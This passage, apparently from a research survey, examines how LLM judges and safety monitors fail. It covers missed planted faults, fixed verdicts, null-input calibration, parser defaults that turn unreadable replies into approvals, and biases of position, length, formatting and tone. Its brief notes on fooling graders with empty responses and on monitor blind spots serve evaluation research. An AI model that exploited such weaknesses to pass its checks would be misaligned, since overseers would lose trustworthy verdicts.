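The result may also not generalise to stronger judges, because all seven judges are small or low-cost models. In the retail test by Han and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 reacted correctly to nearly every single changed action, so a stronger judge with a more concrete criterion can do much better. The seven-judge study covered four domains but doesn't report separate results for them, so it is unclear whether the low R holds in each.

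The judges detected wider scope more often than greater strength, by 0.121 on average (95% interval 0.052 to 0.189). The difference was positive for all seven judges, though only 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed its verdict after 14.0% of strength edits and 9.4% of neutral ones, so the added strength had little effect on its verdicts.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a missing hedge is hard to notice because nothing in the sentence marks its absence. Judges did miss removed hedges more than any other edit (R = 0.210). But they noticed the removal of a condition, which also leaves no trace, more often (0.379) than two of the four kinds of scope edit. A different grouping of the edits, which the researchers tried afterwards, explained more of the variation than grouping them by scope and strength did. The abstract reports that instructions to be accurate affect scope and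 strength in opposite ways, but the body of the paper lists that effect as not measured.

Chen and colleagues kept the criterion fixed, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) also tested changing it. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and the items came from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by clinicians. The verdict correctly reversed in 37.7% of 493 pairs in which one answer met a criterion and the other broke it. When the answer stayed the same and the criterion changed to its opposite, the verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another.

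The experiments had no neutral edits, but the formula for R helps interpret these rates. A judge that ignored its input and returned one of its two verdicts 91% of the time would change its verdict on about 16.8% of pairs. If it returned that verdict 75% of the time, it would change on about 37.7%. The results are therefore compatible with a judge whose verdicts barely depend on the answer or the criterion, though another small model wrote the reversed versions and some may not have been true opposites.

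### Label flips in the Judge Reliability Harness

Chen and colleagues overstate when they write that earlier work on judges had never measured the response to content edits. *MAWILE* (2026) recounts that a 2024 benchmark called FBI planted known faults in answers to see whether judges noticed. In March 2026, five months before Chen and colleagues' paper, Dev, Sloan and colleagues released a RAND tool that makes both kinds of edit (*Judge Reliability Harness*, 2026).

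The tool's *label flip* test rewrites an answer so that it clearly breaks the marking criteria but keeps its topic and structure. Other tests paraphrase the answer or change its layout or length. The researchers used the tool to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. On label flips, the four judges gave the intended verdict an average of 63.3% of the time for HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and 50.0% for FORTRESS, which covers national security and public safety.

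These figures are weak evidence, although they look poor for edits designed to be obvious. Each test had only about ten items, and a judge that gets five out of ten right could have a true rate from about 19% to 81%. The score also differs from R because it counts how often the verdict on the edited version matches the intended one, without checking whether the verdict on the original was different. A judge that fails everything would therefore score 100% on a test where every edited answer should fail.

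The same problem affects the paper's conclusion that formatting disrupts judges more than changes in meaning do. On HarmBench, scores after layout changes averaged between 50.0% and 61.7%, lower than for label flips. But the judges averaged only 68.2% on exact duplicates, so much of the shortfall was present even without layout changes.

The tests on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, are easier to interpret because the tool altered 16 transcripts to break the criteria and 16 to meet them. Claude Opus 4.5 (which replaced Sonnet here) and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had an accuracy of 81.3% and a J of 0.63. But Claude missed 31.3% of the violations and raised false alarms on 6.3% of the other transcripts, while Gemini missed 12.5% and raised false alarms on 25%.

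### Judges that object to every old document

A verdict can change in the right direction for the wrong reason. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) designed a test that separates some of the possible reasons. The judges in the test check whether an answer cites a document that is still in force. The documents are internet standards (RFCs), and their publisher keeps an index of which RFCs have replaced others, so the test needs no human labels.

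Each item asks which document specified something on a given date. A *fault* is an answer that cites an old RFC for a date after its replacement came out. A *date control* is the same answer for a date before the replacement came out, when it was still correct. Together they form a paired edit in which only the date changes. A *decoy* is an answer that cites an old RFC that a newer one amended but did not replace, so the citation is correct even though there is a newer document on the same subject. The judge sees the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence stating that one replaced the other.

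| Judge | Faults caught, of 48 | Date controls flagged, of 48 | Decoys flagged, of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B (pilot study) | 42 | 43 | not tested |

Qwen's catch rate is close to Gemini's, but Qwen objected to almost every old document whatever the date. It passed only five date controls, so it judged both versions correctly in at most five of the 48 pairs, and its J is −0.02. When the prompt included two worked examples, one showing a correct answer that passes, Qwen flagged only five date controls and its J rose to 0.79, which shows that it could compare dates.

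The other four judges clearly did use the date. Their errors came from similar titles, since every decoy they flagged had nearly the same title as the newer document.

Shah and colleagues also gave the judges a line from a record of which documents had been replaced. With a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the faults, as a simple lookup would. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The documents shown to the judges did not change, but Gemini's catches on these 24 faults fell from 23 to 1, GPT-5.5's from 23 to 9, Claude's from 17 to 9 and Gemma's from 13 to 0. In most misses, the judge passed the answer without comment.

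The researchers point out that trusting an official-looking record is defensible, but the verdict had largely stopped depending on the documents. A warning that the record was incomplete brought GPT-5.5 back to 23 catches, Gemini to 22 and Claude to 17, but Gemma to only 5. The warning also brought back false alarms, with GPT-5.5 flagging eight decoys, compared with none when it had the damaged record and no warning.

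These counts include only objections that gave the right reason, that a newer document had replaced the cited one. Gemini objected to 22 of 48 correct answers that cited the newer document, but none of those objections was that the document was out of date. Counting every objection would have raised its false-alarm rate from zero to 46%. It can also inflate catch rates. In the pilot study, when Gemini was given only the citation, it objected to all 24 faults but identified the problem in only 11.

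### When the edit is at fault

A paired test can mislead if its edits carry unintended cues. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to lengthen sentences without changing the claim, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim the evidence doesn't support. The annotators judged that 67.4% of the first batch of 46 lengthened sentences had changed the claim. Revising the instructions three times didn't fix this, but a simple program that rejected sentences containing any of a list of such phrases reduced the figure to 10.9%.

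The replaced standards have a subtler cue, because a new RFC usually repeats much of the abstract of the one it replaces, while an amendment does not. Among pairs with near-identical titles, the typical similarity between abstracts was 0.80 for replacements and 0.17 for decoys, on a scale where 1 means identical. The judges may have relied partly on this resemblance, which would not help with contracts, where an amendment can look nothing like the original.

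Editing can also leave traces in the style. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which plants flaws in research proposals, checks for this by asking which of two versions was edited. Only 14 of 362 responses named a version, but 13 of those were right, so a few of the edits were recognisable. The study also includes *sham edits*, which change the text without adding a flaw. A judge that reacts to signs of editing will react to these too. Neutral edits serve the same purpose for S.

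People sometimes disagree about whether an edit should change the verdict. After Chen and colleagues removed the loaded phrases, one annotator still thought 32 of the 46 lengthened sentences claimed more than the originals, while the other two almost never did. They disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims about it. The researchers excluded both kinds of edit that add length, so their S covers only formatting, style and clause order. A wider set of neutral edits could only have revealed more instability. The decoys raise a similar question, because some of the newer RFCs introduce a new version of a protocol, and a reader could reasonably prefer to cite those.

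The damage from invalid edits can be estimated. If a share e of the content edits doesn't really change the correct verdict, the judge should change its verdict on those only as often as it does after neutral edits, and

measured R = (1 − e) × true R + e × (1 − S).

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) audited 40 errors planted in scientific papers for the study and found 33 valid, 2 that were not errors and 5 ambiguous. If all seven doubtful ones were invalid, e would be 0.175, and a judge with an S of 0.945 that caught every real error would have a measured R of about 0.83. To explain an R of 0.319 for the seven judges of Chen and colleagues, 72% of the edits would have to be invalid, which is implausible because a majority of human readers had confirmed each edit.

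*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) checks each edit for three faults: the planned change may not suit the criterion, the edited text may not carry out the plan, or the expected effect may not hold for that particular item. Its main criticism of the Judge Reliability Harness is that the harness applies the same fixed set of edits to every criterion. Adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage, and layout is relevant to professionalism but not to factual accuracy. *SANE* has a model design the edits for each criterion, and it found faults in judges of professionalism and toxicity where the harness found none.

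Some of SANE's tests share the weakness of the early directional tests. One adds an insult to a neutral text and requires only that the toxicity score not fall, so a judge that always gives the same score passes. SANE also requires scores to cover a reasonable range, which should expose such a judge.

The last difficulty is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, but its first set was so basic that current models solved the benchmark at once. Making harder errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, for example by removing the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every review system did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of tests for fabricated content, warns that results on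 synthetic errors may not carry over to errors that models make naturally.

A judge that misses planted faults is therefore likely to miss real ones, but one that catches them may still fail in use. Gardner and colleagues make the same point about contrast sets, which can show that a model is wrong near a given item but cannot confirm that it is right. Planted faults may be more reliable for comparing judges. SANE's tests of factual accuracy ranked 11 judges much as a human-labelled benchmark did (rank correlation 0.85). The correlation for the Judge Reliability Harness was 0.10.

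## What do blank and identical inputs show?

One way to find a fixed verdict is a paired edit, which tests whether the verdict changes when the content does. Another is a *null input*, which takes the content away and leaves the judge nothing to tell apart. Any preference or approval must then come from something else, such as the instructions, the layout, the model's habits or the surrounding software. Most null inputs have an obvious right verdict and need no human labels, but a judge that always gives that verdict can pass them too.

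| Null input | Right verdict | Constant judge that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer in both slots | Tie | Always says "tie" |
| A blank answer | Fail | Fails everything |
| An answer to a different question | Fail | Fails everything |
| The prompt with the judged text removed | None; the verdict reveals the judge's leaning | Not applicable |

Graders have accepted responses with no content, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*.

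A subtler test is to score a fluent answer against a question it wasn't written for. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) describes this test on an AI system that scores answers to questions about competencies such as collaboration. Answers averaged 3.11 with their own question and 1.69 with a question about another competency, so the scores depended on the match. With a different question about the same competency, they averaged 2.38. That score may be fair, since an answer about collaboration can contain evidence of it whichever question prompted it. The test therefore needs a swapped question unrelated enough that the answer deserves no credit.

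### Content-free calibration

Using null inputs to measure a language model's leaning goes back to *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021). They showed GPT-3 one negative and one positive example review, then asked for the sentiment of "N/A". An unbiased model would have given each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

Their correction divides each label's probability by the probability it gets on the null input, and then picks the label with the larger result. With two labels, this simply moves the threshold. If p is the probability of "Positive" for a real review, the corrected verdict is positive when

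p / 0.618 > (1 − p) / 0.382,

which simplifies to p > 0.618. For one sentiment prompt, a threshold of 68% instead of 50% would have made the model 94% accurate, so the model had the information and the threshold was at fault. Across the tasks tested, the correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The leaning depended on the prompt as well as the model, and changing the examples or their order changed the score for "N/A". A null test therefore has to use the exact prompt that the judge will use.

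The correction doesn't transfer directly to AI judges. "N/A" is a wrong answer to most questions, so a grader that gave it a 50% chance of being correct would be wrong. Null text also isn't neutral in tasks that compare two texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found that a model shown "N/A" as both question and answer leaned towards saying that one supported the other, apparently because the two matched.

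Zhou and colleagues instead estimate the leaning from the average score over a batch of real inputs. With two verdicts, their rule flags every item whose flag score is above the batch average. This is reasonable when about half the items are bad, but if only 7.5% are bad, many good items could score slightly above average and be wrongly flagged.

### Removing part of the input

Removing part of the input can show whether the rest is enough to predict a test set's answers. In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a widely used dataset, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing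 the most common label. It beat that constant choice on six of ten datasets. On the other four, it learned to give the most common label every time.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) traced some of the clues to the people who wrote the hypotheses. For example, writers who were asked for a contradiction often used words such as "nobody" or "no". A model that read both sentences was right on 93.4% of the SNLI items that a classifier could solve from the hypothesis alone, but on only 72.7% of the rest.

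The same check works on a test set for judges. If a monitor can predict which of the AI's replies are harmful from the users' requests alone, a high J on that test set doesn't show that the monitor reads the replies.

Another test withholds the grading materials to see whether a judge uses them. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports this test on three AI graders of Thai bar-exam essays. Agreement among the graders (Krippendorff's alpha) fell from 0.77 to 0.57 without the grading regulation and to 0.47 without the model answer, so both had influenced the scores. Poor verdicts without such materials may only reflect missing evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), for example, judges' balanced accuracy was at most 0.587 without the source documents and at least 0.775 with them.

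### Identical answers

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues checked their judges with pairs of identical answers. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) turned this check into a measurement, the share of identical pairs on which a judge picks a winner. This share is named the judge's "dark current" after the signal that a light sensor produces in darkness.

In the paper's first experiment, three open models each judged 120 identical pairs: 40 of ordinary text, 40 empty and 40 containing only whitespace. All three models declared ties on all 40 ordinary pairs, but Llama 3.1 8B chose a winner on all 80 blank ones. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, combined these results and reported that Llama chose a winner on 66.7% of identical pairs, which wrongly suggested that the model often invents preferences between ordinary duplicates. The revised version reports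 ordinary and blank pairs separately.

The 80 blank verdicts are also weaker evidence than verdicts on 80 different prompts would be. They came from only two prompts, one for each kind of blank pair, each run 40 times at temperature 0. The fault has no effect in a system that rejects blank answers before they reach the judge.

Exact duplicates may be too easy a test, because a model can notice that two texts match without assessing either. Usami and colleagues also wrote 60 pairs of answers that were worded differently but met the same checklist requirements. Llama chose a winner every time, nearly always by position, and Qwen 2.5 14B chose one in 99% of its verdicts. Both models had declared a tie on every ordinary duplicate. Some of these preferences may be defensible, since two answers can meet the same checklist and still differ in quality.

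The researchers avoided that problem in a later test with short programs, which they ran on every permitted input to confirm that two versions always gave the same output. Three newer judges called all 96 equivalent pairs ties, whichever program came first. They also reliably preferred a correct program to a faulty one, and gpt-oss-120b did so every time. A judge can therefore recognise equivalent programs and still distinguish correct ones from faulty ones, at least with simple programs built from eight templates.

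### Why a null test needs a matched test

A judge that always says "tie" passes every test with identical answers. Usami and colleagues therefore showed the judge two pairs of answers for each of 102 items from RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench. The first pair was the better answer and a copy of it, and the second was the better answer and a worse one of similar length. Neutral instructions told the judge to pick the better answer, while strict instructions allowed a choice only if one answer had a material advantage.

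The table gives the results for three of the judges, with two imaginary ones for comparison. Each judge saw the 102 real differences in both orders, which makes 204 verdicts per judge.

| Judge and instructions | Winner chosen between duplicates, of 102 | Better answer chosen, of 204 | Tie, of 204 | Worse answer chosen, of 204 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, neutral | 0 | 168 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, strict | 0 | 120 | 67 | 16 |
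| Qwen 3.6 35B, neutral | 0 | 178 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, strict | 0 | 162 | 14 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-120b, neutral | 2 | 182 | 12 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b, strict | 0 | 177 | 15 | 12 |
| Always says "tie" | 0 | 0 | 204 | 0 |
| Picks an answer at random | 102 | about 102 | 0 | about 102 |

A judge passed the second test if it chose the better answer often enough that the lower limit of its 95% confidence interval was at least 75%. Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.6 passed with neutral instructions but failed with strict ones, although both scored perfectly on duplicates under both sets of instructions.

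Qwen 2.5 missed by a wide margin, with a lower limit of 53.9%. Its ties rose from 1 to 67 while its wrong choices fell by more than half, as one would expect if the strict instructions raised the threshold for choosing. When it chose, it was right 88% of the time, up from 83%, so the strict version could still be useful if a person reviews the ties. Qwen 3.6 missed by only half a percentage point, with a lower limit of 74.5%. Its wrong choices increased along with its ties, which a higher threshold alone wouldn't explain.

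With neutral instructions, gpt-oss-120b had the opposite result. It passed the test with real differences but failed the one with duplicates, choosing a winner on two of 102. The true rate could therefore be as high as 6.0%, above the study's 5% limit, though the observed rate was only 2% and the judge may well be sound. Even if it had chosen no winners on the duplicates, the true rate could still have been as high as 2.9%.

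A judge can pass both tests and still do badly on one kind of item. On 485 further items, Qwen 3.5 35B never chose between duplicates, and under strict instructions it picked the better answer in 80% of comparisons. But on the items about following precise instructions, it did so in only 58 of 154 (38%). The matched test therefore needs enough items of each kind the judge will be used on.

The meaning of a tie depends on the pair. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats a tie between equivalent answers as evidence of less bias, and a tie between answers that differ moderately in quality as lost resolution. The scoring scale can cause that loss. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, so 67% of pairs tied. The same judge then directly compared the responses in 3,662 tied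 pairs where the reference favoured one response. It picked a winner 97.9% of the time, and its accuracy was 78.5%.

### Finding the software's defaults

Sometimes the constant verdict comes from the software, as with the code grader whose missing ratings all became 3s. One sign is a count that contradicts the transcripts. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade a small model's answers to trivia questions. Their first run recorded 190 verdicts of "CORRECT", 10 of "RETRACTED" and none of "INCORRECT", although they had read wrong answers in the transcripts. The parser searched for "CORRECT" first, and because "INCORRECT" contains that word, it recorded every "INCORRECT" verdict as "CORRECT". Matching whole words fixed the error.

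Total counts won't reveal a default that applies only occasionally. To find one, developers can store the raw reply beside each recorded verdict and mark every value that a fallback rule supplied. They can also test the parser without the model by giving it an empty reply, a truncated one, one with both verdict words and one with a missing field. Any verdict the parser returns for the empty reply is a default.

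Published fallback rules show how differently software can treat the same failure:

- **Keyword search.** The parser in *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tries six rules in order. The last one takes the final "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the reply, which could misread "I can't call this correct". If no rule works, the verdict is "Undefined" and counts as an error.
- **A starting value.** In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), models estimate a probability from evidence. After a timeout, the software repeats the request at most once, then records the probability that applied before any evidence, with a flag. Without the flag, the model would seem to have ignored the evidence.
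- **The previous value.** The software in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) repeats a model's last estimate if its requests keep failing, which can look like a firm opinion. In one trial, 37.87% of the estimates were fallbacks.
- **A failing score.** *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* (2026) describes software that labels an unreadable verdict "unknown" and scores it as a safety failure. None of the 72,620 outputs needed this rule.

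The rule for handling unreadable replies can determine the result. Usami and colleagues required replies in JSON, a structured data format, with nothing around it. Their parser rejected 211 of 612 replies from Devstral Small 2 because the model had added code formatting, and the researchers reported no scores for the model. With neutral instructions, the parser rejected 166 of the 204 verdicts on real differences. If the software had recorded unreadable replies as ties, Devstral would have appeared to choose "tie" almost always.

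A judge's reply can also be readable but empty. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) reports judges that returned valid JSON with no usable information, which is harder to notice than a parsing error. If a safety tool treats a missing "violation" field as "no", it will count such a reply as an approval. Refusals can be just as hard to notice because providers mark them differently. *JudgeSense* notes that software that recognises only one provider's marker will report no refusals from the others.

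Some developers read the verdict from the model's probabilities for "YES" and "NO" instead of parsing its text. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) divides the probability of "YES" by the combined probability of both words. This method needs checking too, because the code must recognise every form of each word, and one commercial service returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. If neither word is among them, the formula divides zero by zero and the software again needs a default.

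A high failure rate may come from the settings rather than the model. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 24% of one judge's verdicts were unreadable, compared with almost none of another's. This happened because the first judge's reasoning was deliberately limited to 128 tokens and verdicts were given in free text. The researchers switched to an enforced format and now stop any re-run in which more than 1% of replies are unreadable.

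When failures are rare, a worst-case calculation can show whether they matter. The judges in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) ran out of space on 0.1% to 0.8% of replies. Even if every truncated reply had been as biased as possible, the measured bias would have changed by less than 0.02. With 24% of replies unreadable and the failures spread evenly across good and bad items, a catch rate would be uncertain by up to 24 percentage points under the same calculation.

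## How much do position, length and other surface features decide the verdict?

A pair of identical answers shows what a judge prefers when there is nothing to choose between. In ordinary use the answers differ, so a single verdict could reflect either the better answer or the better-placed one. The *order-swap test* separates the two. The judge compares answers X and Y with X first, then compares them again with Y first. If ties are allowed, there are four possible outcomes:

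| Outcome | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer twice | X wins in both orders | The preference moves with the answer |
| Same slot twice | The first answer wins in both orders | Position decided |
| Tie twice | A tie in both orders | No clear preference |
| One-sided tie | X wins in one order, a tie in the other | A weak preference, or randomness |

One test for position bias shows the judge each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. A judge that always picks slot A fails this test, and its behavior is the pairwise form of a fixed verdict. But the test misses a judge that always picks the longer answer, because that judge picks the same answer in both orders. Passing therefore rules out only position as the deciding factor.

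The position flip rate counts how often the choice changes with the order, whereas *position bias* usually means a lean towards one slot. Suppose there are no ties, the first slot wins twice on a share f of the pairs, and the second slot wins twice on a share s. Then

flip rate = f + s

share of verdicts for the first slot = ½ + (f − s)/2.

Flips in opposite directions cancel in the second formula. In *Reliability without Validity*, MiniMax M2.7's choices were only 0.020 away from an even split between the two slots, but its verdict changed on 18.1% of pairs when their order was swapped.

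Some of those changes were probably random. Repeated runs imply that about 11% of MiniMax's verdicts would have changed even if the order had stayed the same. For Qwen 3 8B, that figure is about 1%, while 18.9% of its verdicts flipped when the order changed, so nearly all of its flips came from position.

The formulas also raise a doubt about the published bias figures. The distance from an even split can be at most half the flip rate, but the paper gives Qwen a distance of 0.192, about twice that limit. The distance and the flip rate come from separate runs, though that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The bias figure may instead be the gap between the two slots (f − s), or ties may have affected it.

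Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers of similar quality 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. This figure may reflect the order of the answers as well as randomness, because Yagubyan shuffled the order between trials.

The paper also reports that GPT-4o-mini favours the first slot, because "A" won the majority on 21 of the 29 questions. Shuffling the answers makes this result hard to interpret. If "A" meant the first slot, a judge with a firm view of the content would have split its votes about evenly. On a typical question 96% of the votes agreed, so the judge would not have been following such a view. If "A" meant one particular answer, the result shows a preference for that answer, whatever its position.

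### Why do measurements of position bias disagree?

Across the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 was near the middle, at 0.041, with a flip rate of 12.3%.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the same Claude model in *BayesJudge* and got very different results. They turned a set of news summaries into 1,000 pairs and had three models compare each pair in both orders. The table covers the pairs where the verdict changed with the order.

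| Judge | Order-dependent pairs | First slot twice | Second slot twice | One-sided tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

If the test used all 1,000 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second in both orders on 79% of them, which is close to a fixed verdict. The second summary was always labelled "B", so the preference may have been for the letter rather than the position.

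A third study, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), finds little position bias in newer models. The researchers tested seven language-model judges and eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They swapped the order of the answers in 439 pairs and measured how much more often verdicts changed after a swap than after repeating the same prompt. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, changed 15% of its verdicts after a swap and 9% after a repeat, an excess of 6 percentage points.

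| Judges | Excess changes after a swap, per 100 verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 21 |
| Five language models of 2026 | 1 to 6 |
| Eight typed decision models | 8 to 24 |

Lukassen and colleagues count an effect as a bias only if the whole 95% interval is above 5 points. By that standard, all eight typed models showed the bias and none of the 2026 language models did. The newer language models could still have it, since the interval for Qwen3.8-27B runs from 2 to 10 points.

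A simple model from Zhang and colleagues helps explain why the results differ so much. Let d be the judge's preference for answer X based on its content, in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that it picks X over Y), and let b be the push towards whichever answer comes first. Then

log-odds of X when X is first = d + b

log-odds of X when Y is first = d − b.

Half the sum of the two gives d, and half the difference gives b. We can't separate d from b with only one order. The favoured answer changes with the order only when b is larger than d in absolute size, so a judge with the same b will flip often on close pairs and rarely on clear ones.

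For Claude Haiku 4.5, the estimates imply a b of about −4.7, which multiplies the odds in favour of the second summary by about 110. The exact size is uncertain. In a test on a simulated judge with a known bias, the method recovered the right direction but only 70% of the size.

Other results fit this model. The median flip rate in *Reliability without Validity* rose from 9% on chatbot answers to 17% on JudgeBench, whose questions are harder. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged about 96% of the JudgeBench items correctly and had flip rates of only about 2% there. Across most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, altering a surface feature reversed 30% of the typed models' verdicts with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

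The news summaries were probably closer in quality than most chatbot answers, which would help explain Claude Haiku 4.5's result. The reply format may also have contributed, since Zhang and colleagues asked for a single letter, while the language models in Lukassen and colleagues' study wrote a short explanation first. No experiment varied only one of these conditions, so their separate effects are unknown. The comparison does show that a position-bias figure describes a judge on a particular task, so a low figure for the same model on another task is weak reassurance.

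The choice of test pairs can also hide position bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured it with identical answers and found at most 0.04 in five models, on a scale from −1 to 1. But identical answers can be too easy a test, and GPT-4o, one of the five, had an excess of 21 points in the swap test on different answers.

### Do judges prefer longer answers?

*Reliability without Validity* measures verbosity bias as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. The largest correlation among the 21 judges was 0.010, and the paper recommends that evaluators using standard pairwise prompts stop treating verbosity as a leading concern.

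Correlations this small are surprising for MT-Bench. According to *JudgeSense*, the people who voted on those comparisons chose the longer answer about 70% of the time. The judges agreed with the experts on roughly 82% of the pairs that were not ties. If the judges were equally likely to disagree whether the experts chose the longer or the shorter answer, they would have chosen the longer answer about 63% of the time (0.70 × 0.82 + 0.30 × 0.18), and the correlation between the verdict and which answer was longer would be about 0.26.

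One possible explanation is that the two orders cancelled out. Suppose the software calculated the length difference as X minus Y in both orders, but recorded the verdict by slot. A judge that always chose the longer answer would then pick the first slot in one order and the second in the other, so the correlation would be zero.

Even a correctly calculated correlation on natural pairs cannot isolate the effect of length, because longer answers are often more complete. An unbiased judge would therefore show a positive correlation. A correlation of zero could mean that the judge ignores length, or that it rewards complete answers and penalises padding by similar amounts. Controlled rewrites avoid this problem by changing an answer's length while keeping its information as constant as possible.

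Soumik paired 50 answers with expanded versions that were about 2.8 times as long but added no new facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts favoring the longer version minus the share favoring the shorter one.

| Judge | Correlation on natural pairs | Bias score on expanded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
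| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

The first column comes from *Reliability without Validity*, so the same models can show almost no correlation and still clearly prefer longer text. Soumik concludes that the direction of the bias differs between model families. With 50 pairs, however, the margin of error is up to about 0.28 either way, so Claude's preference for brevity could be chance. The preference for length in Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro is clear.

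All five models also chose the complete answer over a shortened one in at least 88% of 25 further pairs. They could therefore detect missing content, even though some also rewarded filler.

Lukassen and colleagues found the opposite tendency in the 2026 models they tested. They took pairs of correct answers, one less clearly written than the other, and padded either the worse answer or the better one. The table shows how many more verdicts per 100 changed after padding than when the same comparison was repeated without it.

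| Judge | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 17 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo chose padded answers more often, and the five newer models chose them less often. CALM, the benchmark of judge biases that the study builds on, pads only the worse answer. A judge that penalizes padding passes that test because it already rejects the worse answer. The test has to pad each answer in turn to detect both a bias toward padding and a bias against it.

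The penalty for padding may not be a fault. The prompt told the judges to ignore the answers' length but also to consider their quality, and padding can make a clear answer harder to follow. No human readers checked whether the padded answer was still the better one. The test shows that these models no longer favour padded answers, but it is weaker evidence that they judge them wrongly.

### Formatting, tone and labels

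Formatting affected four of Soumik's five judges more than length did; the exception was Llama 3.3 70B. Each pair presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings, bullet points and bold type. The scores in favour of markdown were +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

People may also find formatted text easier to read, so Soumik asked two annotators to judge 30 of the pairs. The annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four AI judges with the strongest preference for it. With so few annotators and pairs, chance could explain the smallest of these gaps, but probably not the largest.

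Tone had the strongest effect in the study by Lukassen and colleagues. When the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the 2026 language models chose it 55 to 77 percentage points less often. The typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. But the original pairs differed mainly in clarity, and a theatrical explanation of a maths problem may be less clear. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which suggests that part of the effect came from rewrites that made particular answers worse.

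Labels allow a cleaner test because changing them leaves the answer untouched. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) labelled each answer with a sentence about its author or date, then swapped the two labels without moving the answers. It used 100 pairs of explanations from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. The table shows how often each judge picked the first answer.

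| Judge and material | Labels compared | First answer has the first label | First answer has the second label | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explanations | 2025 or 1950 | 72% | 42% | 30 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | 2025 or 1950 | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
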